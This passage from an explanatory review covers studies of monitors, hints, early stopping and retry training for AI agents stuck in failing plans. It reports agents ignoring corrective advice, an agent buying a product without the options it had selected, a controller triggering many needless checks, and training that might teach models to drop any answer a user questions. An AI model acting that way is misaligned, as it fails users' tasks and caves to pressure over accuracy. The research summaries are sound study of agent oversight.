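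The higher figure partly reflects how the researchers grouped the sessions, because agents that keep going wrong usually get more advice and end up in the other group. Across both groups, the recovery rate was 85%. That rate still doesn't measure how often the advice helped, because some agents would have recovered without it, as the researchers saw when advice arrived late.

In a controlled comparison, the system found a fault in 18.6% of its checks when it only looked for faults and in 15.1% when it also gave advice, a reduction of about a fifth. In a separate 15-day trial, developers had to intervene 4.2% less often when the system was on. The advice seems to help, but much less than a 90% recovery rate suggests.

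Agents can also disregard the advice. This was the most common reason for failure in the unrecovered sessions the researchers examined by hand, accounting for 37% of them. TellOnce, by contrast, can block an action.

Advice can lower a capable agent's success rate. Wang and colleagues also tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 comments on another agent's mistakes while that agent works. The comments raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's from 66.6% to 63.4%. The researchers think the comments disrupted the stronger model's reasoning. It also likely mattered that more of the stronger model's runs would have succeeded without comments, so more of the comments risked turning a success into a failure.

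*Sentry* (2026) describes a fixed warning that helped in one task and did harm in another. An agent on a shopping site kept repeating a search, and the warning got it to try something else. In the other task, the agent had correctly selected a product's options, but the page looked the same afterwards, so the warning appeared again. The agent left the page, then bought the product without the options.

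Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, compared four kinds of hint on 90 programming bugs with three models. Their software looked for signs that an agent was stuck, such as three identical commands in a row or a long series of very similar steps. A language model judged most of the cases, recording whether the agent was really stuck, whether the behavior continued and whether the agent made a useful change:

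| Hint | Useful change after a valid alarm | Bugs fixed, out of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not measured | 101 |
| A brief reminder of what the agent was doing | 67.8% | 105 |
| A reminder with standard advice | 59.2% | 104 |
| A reminder in a structured format | 52.6% | 99 |
| Advice written by another model | 56.1% | 103 |

Brief reminders had the highest response rate, but part of their lead comes from the mix of cases. Agents rarely made a lasting change after repeating an identical command, and the structured format had 68 such cases while the brief reminder had 16. Without these cases, the rates are 71% for the brief reminder and 67% for the structured format. The hint may itself affect the mix, since an agent that ignores it can trigger further alarms.

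The main experiment doesn't show how often agents would have changed course without a hint, but a pilot study gives some indication. The same loop returned after 34 of 55 alarms (62%) without hints and after 20 of 45 (44%) with them. The samples are small, but they suggest hints can break some loops.

Breaking agents out of loops did little to help them fix bugs, however. With brief reminders, agents fixed 15 bugs that they had missed without hints, but missed 11 that they had fixed without hints. The researchers ran each combination only once, so chance could account for many of these changes. An agent that stops repeating a search still has to find the bug. Also, more than a third of the alarms about similar steps went to agents that weren't stuck.

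### Stopping early

If a run is very likely to fail, stopping it may be better than trying to repair it. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained probes on models' internal activity to predict failure. Their system checks the agent after each of its first six actions and ends the run if the predicted risk is above a preset limit. The limit is like the minimum targets that Simonson and Staw tested, except that the agent does not set it or know about it.

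Repeated checks can stop too many runs that would have succeeded. If each of six checks let through 98% of these runs, between 88% and 98% would pass all six, depending on whether the checks stopped different runs or the same ones. The researchers therefore set the limits for all the checks jointly, aiming to keep at least 90% of successful runs. This cut token use by 25% to 60%, depending on the model and the task.

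The tests used small models in a crafting game and on a shopping site, so the savings may not carry over to current coding agents. The probes could often predict failure after the first action, when the agent had done little work it could be reluctant to abandon, so they were probably detecting early misunderstandings or tasks that were too hard for the model. Stopping early saves money in these cases, but it isn't evidence that the agent was escalating its commitment to a failing plan.

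A simpler rule is to stop the agent after a fixed number of steps, like the spending limits that Heath studied. Wang and colleagues compared a step limit with their monitor, allowing each to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. On Qwen3.6-27B, the step limit caught 19.8% of failures and saved 11.4% of tokens, while the monitor caught 30.5% and saved 20.4%. The step limit works because failing runs tend to be longer.

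### Why good judgment became bad advice

In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) tested whether a cheap model could decide when an agent should change course. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked on 21 command-line tasks. When commands kept failing, output repeated or ten steps had passed, a controller chose whether the agent should continue, investigate, recover or abandon the task. When the agent said it had finished, the controller either accepted this or sent the agent back to check its work.

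The main controller was Jev, a model built to choose between fixed options. Vats compared it with no controller, a set of fixed rules, Claude Haiku 5.5 and a placebo that chose at random, using the proportions in which Jev had made its choices during development:

| Controller | Tasks completed | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | $0.191 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 |
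| Jev | 73.0% | $0.206 |
| Random choices | 71.4% | $0.156 |

Jev raised the cost per task by an average of 19% without changing the overall success rate. With so few tasks, its true effect on success could be more than ten percentage points in either direction. The evidence on cost is stronger. The placebo, which gave random advice, did not raise the cost, so the extra expense came from Jev's choices, not simply from having a controller.

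Yet Jev's judgments contained real information. Vats gave it 53 cases in which Sonnet, working without a controller, had said it was finished. Sonnet's work was correct in 46 of them. Jev was inclined to accept 24 cases, of which 23 were correct, and to doubt 29, of which 23 were also correct. So it doubted 6 of the 7 failures, but also half of the successes. Its doubt therefore has a likelihood ratio of:

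(6 / 7) / (23 / 46) ≈ 1.7

The odds that the work was wrong started at 7 to 46, so after Jev expressed doubt they should have been:

(7 / 46) × 1.7 ≈ 0.26

That is a 21% probability, up from 13%, so Jev correctly rated these cases as riskier, but the work was still probably correct. Jev triggered a check whenever its estimated chance of success fell below one half. Its estimates were far too low, so most of Sonnet's checks confirmed correct work. Even when the work was wrong, a check could help only if Sonnet found the mistake and fixed it.

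The same problem arises when a developer objects to too many good plans. To decide whether a check is worthwhile, a controller has to compare the resources it uses with the chance that it will turn a failure into a success. Jev was asked only which option seemed right. A controller that corrected for its tendency to underestimate the chance of success would have requested far fewer checks.

The largest savings would have come from abandoning hopeless runs. Of the 17 failures without a controller, 10 ended when the agent ran out of time or money. But no controller abandoned a run in any of the 315 trials, and the placebo did not have that option. On one task, all 15 attempts failed, and each continued until it reached a limit. The probability Jev gave to abandoning a run was barely better than chance at identifying failures.

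### Training models to try again

These remedies don't change the model. Two studies from 2025 tested whether practice with feedback makes a model better at using it, and they reached opposite conclusions. Both used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers so that it becomes more likely to give similar ones.

Ordinary training that rewards a model for answering correctly in one attempt can make its answers less varied. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* that after such training, Qwen2.5-3B gave the same wrong answer five times in about 70% of the cases it failed, even though they told it to try again.

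The researchers then gave the model several attempts during training, with a message such as "try again" after each wrong answer. They rewarded it more for succeeding early and penalized it for repeating answers. This raised success over five attempts by up to 14%. On their main mathematics test, for example, Qwen2.5-3B solved 88.5% of the problems, compared with 79.7% after ordinary training.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, found no clear advantage with the same model. They also objected to how the earlier study had compared the two kinds of training:

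| | "Try again" helps | Basic feedback helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Main training problems | Varied mathematics problems | School arithmetic |
| Attempts allowed in the test | 5 | 8 |
| Test of the model with feedback training | Attempts with feedback | Both with feedback and independently |
| Test of the model with ordinary training | Independent attempts | Both with feedback and independently |

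The objection is fair, because a model that has just learned that its answer is wrong can rule it out, while a model making independent attempts may repeat it. Some of the reported gain could come from the test. But Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared training with feedback to training with a blank message in its place. Both models had five attempts, and the one trained with feedback had a peak success rate more than 8% higher.

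The negative result has weaknesses too. Ordinary training had already brought this model to 93% on the same school arithmetic test in the earlier study, which left little room for improvement. Liu, Song and colleagues also set the temperature to zero when testing, which makes a model give almost the same answer every time, so their eight independent attempts may have provided little more information than one.

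If so, their results look better for feedback training than they suggest. The model trained this way did worse on independent attempts but about equally well over eight attempts with feedback. It made more mistakes at first and then corrected more of them. Two of the three training methods rewarded late and early successes equally, so they did little to encourage a good first answer. The third reduced the reward for later answers, as the earlier study had done, and the gap in first answers shrank.

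Practice probably helps small models use a second attempt, though by less than the headline gain of 14%. But in both studies the model was told it was wrong only when it was, so the training could also have taught it to abandon any answer a user questions.

### Which human remedies have a counterpart

Three of the remedies for people have a reasonably close counterpart among these studies:

| Human remedy | Closest test with agents | Result |
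|---|---|---|
| Replacing the decision-maker | Starting a new copy | Little gain from a clean start, more when the new copy could use the old edits |
| Minimum targets | Stopping when the predicted risk passes a limit | Saved tokens but ended some good runs |
| Spending limits | Stopping after a set number of steps | Caught fewer failures than a monitor |
| Sending the warning through a trusted person | None among these studies | — |
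| Lowering the threat of failure | None among these studies | — |
| Judging the process | None among these studies | — |

The missing tests would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter could send an agent the same warning from a partner in some runs and from an opponent in others. A prompt could also say that abandoning the plan would not count against the agent, or that a reviewer would judge how it made the decision. An agent may have no career to protect, but a prompt can give it one, as with the vice president in Barkett and colleagues' experiment.
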